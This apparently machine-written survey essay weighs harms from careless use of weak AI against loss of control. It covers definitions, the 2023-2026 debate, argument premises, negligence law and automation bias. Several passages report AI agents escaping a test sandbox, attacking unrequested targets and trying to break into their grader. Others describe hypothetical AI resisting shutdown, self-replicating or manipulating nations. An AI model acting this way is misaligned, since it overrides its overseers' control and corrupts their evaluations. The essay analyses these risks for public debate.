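# The argument that irresponsible use of relatively weak AI is a greater concern than AGI escaping control

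## What counts as relatively weak AI, and how the dispute arose

Many scholars, journalists and campaigners consider the irresponsible use of relatively weak artificial intelligence (AI) a greater concern than the prospect of a much more capable AI escaping human control. They are concerned about the damage done when companies and governments carelessly build or apply systems that could not overpower anyone: violated rights, lost livelihoods, concentrated wealth and power, and a weaker rule of law. On the other side, many AI researchers, and lately the heads of the largest AI companies, fear that future systems could act against human interests without anyone being able to stop them, and in the worst case kill everyone. The dispute reached a wide public in 2023 and resurfaced more intensely in September 2026. It is partly about terminology, since "weak", "general" and "existential" each have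 several meanings in this field.

### Power over people, not skill

A relatively weak AI is a system that cannot overpower or escape the people and institutions around it. Its harm therefore comes from what people do with it, such as selling it, trusting it, using it against someone, or leaving it running when they should have checked it. The definition doesn't limit how well the system can do its work. A chess program that can beat every living player still counts as weak, because it has no power over them.

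The older terms "narrow AI" and "weak AI" sound similar to "relatively weak AI" but mean different things. A narrow system does one job or a few, such as reading X-rays or ranking job applicants. In June 2023, a group of AI researchers writing in The Conversation contrasted narrow AI with "general" and "super" AI. A chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs software is not narrow, but it may still be weak in the sense meant here. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name "weak AI" to the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" to the view that a computer with the right program would actually have a mind. Many people now use "weak AI" for any machine that behaves cleverly without having a mind, but knowing whether a machine has a mind doesn't tell us whether anyone can switch it off.

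Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ on how full the range must be. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, define it as systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* sets a higher bar, using AGI to mean a future system that can do almost everything humans can. A 2016 survey of researchers used a still stricter concept, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The best models of 2026 arguably already meet the loosest of these definitions, but they do not meet the strictest.

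Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord includes unrecoverable dystopias. Swoboda and colleagues limit the term to extinction, arguing that most people in the AI debate use it that way. They also show that writers in both camps switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether the terms differ in meaning. The wider definition is more useful for this dispute because some outcomes feared by critics of careless use of AI, such as an entrenched tyranny, would be permanent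 without killing everybody.

### What losing control would mean

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. A trading program that loses its owner's money for ten minutes until someone unplugs it has malfunctioned, but this does not count as loss of control because a person could still stop it.

The standard story of how control could fail, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from the difficulty of writing down exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found he could no longer eat. The next step is the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system will tend to pursue these things whatever its final goal. The system then improves its own abilities,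 each improvement making the next one easier, until it far outstrips its makers. When they notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goal, it resists, and by then it can anticipate their moves. Each step is open to dispute, and the story also depends heavily on general intelligence.

Two computer scientists, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, looked for a notion of dangerous power that does not lean on it. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would meet two conditions:

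- it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has done so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included;
- no group of humans then living could reverse or stop the change, even if every one of them agreed to try.

Prepotent AI is roughly the opposite of relatively weak AI, and its definition does not mention intelligence. Critch and Krueger explain why with the example of a virus that kills a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system, and it destroys the host as a side effect of copying itself. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough to make an AI technology prepotent: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can react, and manipulating whole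 nations into handing over control.

This argument is about what is possible, with no estimate of how likely it is. Still, it is a reason to doubt a claim in Transformer that loss of control depends on AGI. General ability would surely help a system escape control, but a system might be impossible to stop without being good at everything.

### Three cases

A hypothetical welfare office scores claimants with a simple formula. A claimant gets two points for a recent change of address and three for an earlier overpayment, and anyone with five or more loses their payments until an investigator has time to look. A clerk could do the sum on paper. Some readers will doubt that this is AI, but it fits Critch and Krueger's deliberately broad definition, which counts any automated decision-making unit. The formula is relatively weak because it has almost no skill and cannot escape anyone's control.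 Officials could drop it in an afternoon, and a court could order them to. But a claimant who can no longer pay the rent is helpless against it, because a very powerful institution controls the money and has chosen to follow the score.

According to Transformer, the first society-wide AI risks will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else, because progress so far has left models far ahead of people at some tasks and well behind them at others. The worrying fields are biology and computer intrusion. In a precedent from chemistry, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that an AI system designed to find medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. The system is relatively weak because someone still has to make a molecule and release it to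 hurt anyone, so the danger is misuse, meaning deliberate use to do harm.

Swoboda and colleagues treat accident and misuse as one pathway to extinction and AI with goals of its own as another, so even a relatively weak system can in principle pose an existential risk. "Relatively weak" therefore does not mean "does little harm". The field a system has mastered also matters, because a system would need skill at breaking into computers or persuading people to escape its operators' control, and skill at designing molecules would not help it do that.

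The hardest case to classify is a frontier model of late 2026, meaning one of the most capable in existence. It proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. It still counts as relatively weak under the definition, because its mathematical ability does not stop its owner from switching off the servers it runs on.

Events in the summer of 2026 cast some doubt on that verdict. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test in a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the OpenAI case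 as a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added monitoring, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Whether those agents were relatively weak depends on which people and institutions count as being "around" a system. The agents escaped a test environment, but companies, network operators and governments could still find them and shut them down, and they were nowhere near prepotent. Some systems of 2026 evidently fall in between, able to escape a particular overseer for a while but not everyone.

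The verdict can also change over time. An off switch works while the model runs only on its owner's machines and the owner notices that something is wrong. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The owner's switch would not reach those computers. Critch and Krueger allow for this kind of change, since on their account a technology can become prepotent after its deployment. Even when a switch works, people may not dare to use it if hospitals or banks have come to depend on the system.

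### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in 1951. It became a public controversy in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Within weeks, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that fears of machines taking control were science fiction presented as science, and that experts had been warning for years about risks that were already real.

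People on both sides still cite a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

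The counter-statements followed in June. The journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It objected that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, which benefits technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The researchers in *The Conversation* called for attention to tangible risks, such as those from automated decisions about people. Others refused to choose between present harms and doomsday risks. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected to critics who wanted to push the question of extinction "into the distant future", and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing present harms as well.

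For the next three years the critics made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and posts, which is one reason their position is hard to define precisely. When Swoboda and colleagues looked in 2025 for scholarly work that set out the argument rigorously, they found hardly any.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Fortune reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values), supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Maxwell noted that Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models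 low, so his estimate concerns systems that don't exist yet. It is a personal estimate, and he gave no calculation for it.

Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of the big laboratories joined in. Amodei published an essay at ten in the morning, Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman did so at half past twelve, and Hassabis followed in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should halt. He also thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not yet act coherently in the world and could teach researchers little about how later ones might go wrong. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting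 for the government, and said that otherwise the call for a slowdown was a bid to capture the regulators.

The critics answered within two days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), opened with an incident from that spring in which an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship. The chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components, and aircraft were in the air to support a boarding before officials caught the error. Marcetic argued that AI is dangerous because it is flawed and people rush it into use, whether or not it ever becomes smarter than they are. In October the science writer Philip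 Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, criticised the framing itself as a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

The sides do not line up with political camps. On the day Lennard's piece appeared, another magazine of the American left published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) took the opposite view and urged readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026), a self-described progressive, agreed with President Trump that fears of extinction were overblown and said he worried far more about people using AI to hurt one another. Franzen also cites a poll of roughly 2,300 people from that month, in which 64% thought that advanced AI was likely to endanger human survival at some point and 80% foresaw heavy job losses within a decade. The pollster is aligned with the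 Democrats, and a technology policy institute has accused it of asking leading questions. If the figures are even roughly right, many people hold both worries.

By November, one of the most prominent voices on the other side was putting more weight on human conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the idea of a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that even loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

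## The argument and its premises

People who call the careless use of relatively weak AI the "greater concern" seldom say in what respect it is greater. The phrase can mean at least six things:

- the harm is more likely to happen;
- it is worse in expectation, that is, after multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability;
- it is more urgent, so delay costs more;
- it is easier to act on, because people already know what would reduce it;
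- it is better evidenced, because there are records of it happening;
- justice requires dealing with it first, because someone is wronging particular people now and owes them a remedy.

### How the six meanings come apart

Suppose, for illustration, that careless use of AI is certain to kill 100,000 people, and that loss of control has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion. Careless use is a thousand times more likely to do its damage, but loss of control causes more expected deaths, at 8 million. Careless use causes more only if the chance of loss of control is below 1 in 80,000. Two people could therefore agree about every present harm and still rank the dangers differently, because one puts that chance at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million.

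The urgency of preventing loss of control depends on how soon it could happen and how long safeguards would take to develop. If it were twenty years away and the safeguards took twenty-five years, the work would already be late. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which surveys sceptical arguments and rejects most of them, makes this point against critics who think there is plenty of time. It compares waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

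Justice is a separate reason for concern. A lawyer whose clients lost their benefits because of a faulty score can consistently believe that AGI escaping control would be far worse than anything a welfare office can do, and still insist that the office owes her clients their money this week.

Researchers who study present-day AI have equally varied motives, which the label "near-term" hides. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, some may think that people alive today should come first, some that advanced AI is very far off or hard to predict, and some that the stakes of today's problems are as high as those of any future ones.

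Experts also rank risks differently depending on the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated racing between developers slightly higher for average severity than concentration of power, but gave concentration of power a higher chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (18.0% against 16.6%). When they assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell to 11% for concentration of power and 7% for racing. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to everyday carelessness, ranked 20th for severity but 8th when the experts named their top three concerns.

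The most important comparison here is between concentration of power and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The experts gave misalignment roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe, falling to 9% with precautions. These figures are too close to those for concentration of power to show which is worse. The survey also defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Part of the gap between severity and concern may come from the survey's design, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

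### The argument in numbered steps

Swoboda and colleagues took several popular arguments against AI existential risk and rewrote them as numbered premises, without attributing the result to any one critic. The same can be done for the claim that careless use is the greater concern:

1. People who build and use relatively weak AI irresponsibly already do serious damage to rights, livelihoods and the rule of law, and they concentrate wealth and power.
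2. This damage will grow, and some of it will be hard to undo.
3. Loss of control is unlikely, distant or too uncertain to rank.
4. The possible severity of loss of control does not outweigh the first three points.
5. Attention, money and law are limited, so one danger must come first.

The conclusion is that irresponsible use of relatively weak AI is the greater concern and should have priority.

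Premise 1 is about the present, but premise 2 is a forecast, even though critics often present their case as fact against speculation. Questions such as how many jobs AI will eliminate, or whether a company's power will prove permanent, are also about the future, although critics can extrapolate from things that have already happened.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about which of these premises people dispute. It used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. On jobs, almost half concerned forecasts. If this pattern holds more widely, the first premise is the least contested and most of the dispute is over the second and third. However,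 podcast guests are an unusual sample, and someone who is optimistic about extinction risk need not be worried about present harms.

Premise 3 combines three claims that people often treat as one. A distant event need not be unlikely, since a person can be nearly certain that something will happen in fifty years. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was imminent.

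Calling loss of control too uncertain to rank creates a different problem, because careless use then can't be ranked above it. The critic can still argue that people should work on problems they understand. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, made this point by comparing fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the reply that companies are already spending heavily on developing advanced AI, so a better comparison would be planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

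Premises 3 and 4 work together, as in the invented example, where the severity of extinction stopped being decisive only when its probability fell below 1 in 80,000. Longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority, would set the threshold far lower because they also count the generations who would never be born. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on the arguments for AI takeover, notes that doubts about such risks change the relative priority of immediate and distant harms from AI, and also make work on poverty, global health or climate change more attractive. So even if loss of control is unlikely, careless use of AI is a priority only if premise 1 holds and the damage is great enough to compete with problems such as malaria.

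The argument needs premise 5 to get from a judgement about which risk is worse to a choice about which to fund. Someone can think careless use is worse without wanting to cut any funding for research on loss of control, unless the two compete for the same money.

The argument also rests on the unstated premise that the two dangers are separable. If the same haste causes both, or the same inspection regime would reduce both, then which one to address first makes little practical difference. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think many technical problems matter for both present and future systems. The argument works only if addressing either danger would leave a large part of the other untouched.

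### Which version needs which premises

Few critics need all of this. What they need depends on which kind of "greater" they mean.

| Meaning of "greater concern" | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More likely | Premise 1, and that loss of control is not certain | How bad either danger would be |
| Worse in expectation | Premises 1, 2 and 4, and usually that loss of control is unlikely | Who suffers, and whether anyone is to blame |
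| More urgent | Premises 1 and 2, and usually that loss of control is distant | Which danger is worse if it happens |
| Easier to act on | Premise 1, and remedies that work today | How likely loss of control is |
| Better evidenced | Premise 1, and that evidence for loss of control is thin | Whether loss of control will happen |
| Owed first as justice | Premise 1, and a duty to those already wronged that greater dangers do not cancel | How likely or distant loss of control is |

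Each version also needs premise 5 and separability as soon as the critic wants one danger to have priority over the other.

The versions of the argument that are easiest to prove are the least useful against someone who fears extinction. Nobody disputes that harm that has already happened is more likely than harm that has not. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further. It ranks AI risks by how well evidenced and how tractable they are, and concludes that governments should put observable harms first, above all surveillance and the concentration of power. This is sensible advice for a regulator who must justify each decision, but as a general rule it would put any unprecedented disaster at the bottom of the list, however bad.

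The organisation AlgorithmWatch takes a more modest position. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus, because highly capable models already need governing. This position requires only the view that AGI gets too much of the attention, not premise 3 or a ranking of the two dangers.

### Lazar, Howard and Narayanan on urgency and control

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on 30 May, in reply to the one-sentence extinction statement released that day. They granted that recent progress had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, but denied that preventing such an AI from causing extinction was a global priority, because a global priority must be urgent as well as important. Other AI risks, they wrote, "are as important, and are much more urgent".

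Their first reason was that, whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it, and much sooner. They meant negligent and reckless users as well as malicious ones. They added that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from those who control it and use it to accumulate power and wealth. The industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to do that, and the rules they proposed for future rogue systems would entrench them further.

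The next argument was that present harms were more urgent. If the signatories really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. Since they had not, Lazar and his co-authors concluded that most of them thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. AI was already causing other harms, which people could reduce without waiting for any advance.

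This inference is the weakest part of the essay. A company that fears its next model may still carry on because it expects a less careful rival to overtake it if it stops. The signatories' expectations have also changed. Amodei, who signed, was worrying by September 2026 about what a swarm of agents might do within a year. The point about rogue humans is stronger, since people will usually be able to use a dangerous capability before any AI system uses it against them. But a risk can be sooner and more likely without being as bad, and the essay offers little support for its claim that the other risks are as important as extinction. Premise 4 is mostly assumed, because the essay names inequality and the loss of freedom without comparing them to everyone's death.

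The essay relies less on separability. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare society for new ones. They asked why anyone would trust us with future AI if we neglect the problems we have.

Lazar has since dropped much of the ranking. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he called the complaint that future risks draw attention away from current harms "wrong on every level". He argued that whether campaigning for one cause hurts another is an empirical question, and that future risks might be morally more serious than present ones. He also wrote that discrimination by machine-learning systems has so far done less damage than the research literature might have led people to fear, and he credited researchers who raised the alarm early. If he is right, one of the best-known "present harms" was once a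 prediction, and acting on it helped limit the damage.

### Marcus and mediocre AI

Two months before the statement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that his near-term worry was "mediocre AI", not superintelligent machines. By this he meant unreliable AI that has many users and wide access to the world.

Marcus argued that an AI's power, which often comes down to access, matters much more than its intelligence. A single fool with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Language models did little harm while they were laboratory curiosities, but by 2023 criminals had heard of them and developers were connecting them to other software. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let the models operate almost any program, although they still made things up. Marcus cited a report by Europol, the European police agency, on fraud, propaganda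 and terrorism, and imagined how such abuse might escalate to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. He gave no probability for this and said nobody knew it.

All of this supports premises 1 and 2, but Marcus rejected premise 5 outright. "It's not an either/or situation," he wrote, and he called ranking the risks a red herring. He noted that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but said that was no reason to stop working on it. He had also signed the open letter calling for a pause. By June 2023 he was closer to ranking them. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reported him saying that society should attend to the real dangers, starting with disinformation in elections.

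"Mediocre" is now a poor word for models that prove famous theorems, but the argument doesn't need it, because it depends on unreliability and access. Skorburg (2026) gives a current version in *Will AI Harm Us?*, arguing that the capabilities of AI agents have far outpaced their reliability. He thinks this gap protects us from a sudden takeover for now, but it "won't stay open forever". He expects that closing it will mostly mean rebuilding human work around what AI can do, which worries him more than a rebellion. On this view, the gap is a reason both to doubt the danger in premise 3 and to expect more of the danger in premise 2.

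Marcus's position still had two parts in September 2026. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that superintelligence would presumably arrive eventually, but said that nobody had convincingly explained how it would then kill every last human. He was more troubled by the concentration of power in AI companies, which he said a decade of talk about doom had helped cause.

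### What the arrival of AGI would change

If a company announced an AGI that could do almost everything people can, critics who had called AGI distant would be wrong, and critics who had called loss of control unlikely because existing systems were too limited would lose their reason for saying so. Either group could argue instead that people can keep an AGI under control, or that even a hostile one could not kill everybody. These may be good arguments, but they are new ones, and they need evidence about AGI rather than about the weaknesses of earlier models.

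Some critics state this limit themselves. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the view, developed with Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a "normal technology", but said that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves in a runaway cycle. The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to such scepticism. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, and that the best of them show at most that superintelligence will come more slowly and unevenly than its believers expect. If Williams is right, an argument built on premise 3 will eventually stop holding, though no one knows when.

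The argument is stronger without premise 3. Suppose the new AGI does exactly what its owner wants and stops when told to. Nobody has lost control of it, and it still counts as relatively weak by the definition used in this dispute. But its owner can now replace most of a workforce, watch a whole population and out-argue any regulator. Every complaint about people who control technology and use it to accumulate power applies with more force. Lazar makes the same point about superintelligence in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute: it could be perfectly safe and still take decisions away from democratic publics. Lazar and Pascal ask the prior question of whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all.

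Dropping premise 3 makes the argument harder to defend. If a critic accepts a 5% chance that AGI kills everyone, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, and few present harms come near that. To maintain that careless use is worse in expectation, the critic must show that it could also lead to vast and permanent harm, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove. Otherwise the claim has to rest on urgency, on what people can fix today, or on what they owe to those already harmed.

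## How careless building and use cause harm

The argument's first premise is that irresponsible conduct already does serious damage. To test it, we need a way to tell such conduct from bad luck. Irresponsible development and use means building, selling or applying a system without the care its foreseeable harm calls for, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Courts have long dealt with a very similar question in negligence law, and we can use their standard here.

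### The negligence test

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* sank off a New York pier with a cargo of flour. The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, used the case to turn carelessness into a comparison of costs. As *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* states the rule, someone breaches a duty of care when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution they left out, P is the probability of injury and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution costing $1,000 would have removed a 1% chance of losing $500,000, leaving it out was negligent, because the expected loss was $5,000. So negligence requires a foreseeable harm, an affordable precaution, and the failure to take it.

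A company can't defend an untested product by pointing out that its rivals don't test theirs either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the owner still lost the case because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. *Operational Agency* (2026) quotes the reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and applies it to AI developers.

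Misuse differs from negligence because the user intends the harm. The two can occur together, as when a fraudster clones a voice with a tool whose maker left out obvious safeguards.

An accident differs from carelessness because nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. This distinction is harder to apply to AI, since developers can rarely predict exactly how a model will fail. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the proposal that courts should ask only whether failures of that general kind were foreseeable, and accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care. For example, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats invented legal citations as a foreseeable engineering risk, so a lawyer who files one can't claim that the error was unforeseeable.

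Some harm remains even when everyone is careful. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI tool. Accuracy rose overall, but in 12 observations, or 0.2%, a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the tool's wrong one. A hospital that adopts the tool after such a trial may harm a patient without being negligent.

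### Systems that do not work as sold

The simplest kind of carelessness is to sell or buy a system that can't do its job. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by what had gone wrong. Some tasks were impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Some products lacked a safety feature. Nest Labs, for example, recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm because users could switch it off by accident with a gesture. Other systems failed in conditions their makers hadn't planned for.

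Some sellers overstated what their AI could do. The start-up ScaleFactor offered AI that would replace accountants, but dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. Amazon said police should set its face recognition to at least 95% confidence, but it had marketed the product with settings of 80% or 85% and put the advice to raise them in manuals that customers didn't read.

Raji and colleagues complain that critics also tend to assume the products work. There is little point in asking whether a hiring tool is fair if it can't tell good candidates from bad ones. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) cites a video interview tool that gave a candidate a much higher score when testers added a bookshelf to the background.

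In 2022 Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control "extremely premature", arguing that a machine must function before it can become too capable. That claim is much less convincing now, but the rest of their argument holds up better because it concerns particular products and tasks. Predictive policing, for example, needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, and no model, however capable, can recover crimes that nobody recorded.

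More capable models can even encourage this carelessness. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, expects managers to give models jobs beyond their abilities because the models are cheap and never complain. A person given such a job usually admits they can't do it, but he writes that the models of early 2025 would try and fail without reporting it.

### Predictions that cannot justify a decision

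A system can work as specified without justifying what an institution does with it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition includes a model that rejects college applicants because it predicts they will get low grades, but not a hand-written points formula.

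A fictional state, West Dakota, illustrates the problem. It replaces its minimum driving age with a driving test and a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict risk, so families who can afford it move. The developers had too few accidents to learn from, so they used speeding violations instead, which makes the model less accurate than they hoped. Teenagers who pass think they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to appeal against.

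The most fundamental of the paper's seven objections is that people can't tell what to do from a good prediction alone. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city. Extra tutoring would help only the first. Another objection is that models often predict a stand-in for what people care about. For example, courts may want to know about future crime, but the model predicts future arrests.

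The health-software company Epic claimed its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the tool by the time outside researchers measured its score at 0.63.

Wang and colleagues studied eight widely used applications and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every one. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them. Others argue that some decisions need only a prediction, such as whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on whether it will rain and has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like that. Eight cases can't prove that none exists, but they are a good reason to put the burden of proof on the seller.

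More capable models may predict better without closing the gap between predicting and deciding. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) now treats that gap as a research problem, and its co-authors include all four people who wrote the earlier paper. Narayanan describes the remedy as estimating what an intervention would change for each person, which takes more data and often an experiment.

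### Automation bias

Human review, which institutions often cite as a safeguard against such harm, is weaker than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. On those images, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

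Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and dropped a wrong judgement to follow correct advice in 29. The figure in the lung trial was 0.2%.

Part of the difference comes from which images are counted. Dratsch's figures cover only the images with wrong suggestions. Averaged over all 40 images, the loss is about 18 percentage points for the inexperienced readers and 11 for the very experienced. The experimenters also made 30% of the suggestions wrong, whereas a well-tested tool is wrong less often and so misleads people less often.

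Motivation also seems to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine relied on paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work.

People trained to be critical of AI can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. After statistical adjustment, the doctors whose chatbot gave wrong advice on three of the cases scored 14 points lower than the rest.

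People who use AI agents have to check the agents' actions as well as their answers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 software developers about how they supervise agents that write code. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey didn't measure damage, and many of the approved actions were probably harmless. But a command can delete data and leave no trace in the code the developer later reviews.

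Simple precautions can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors used a newer version of ChatGPT whose answers included deliberate errors. The half who also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic-light warning for each case scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The warning was based on the average of ratings by three models from different families, so it works best when those models don't all make the same mistakes.

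### One error, many people

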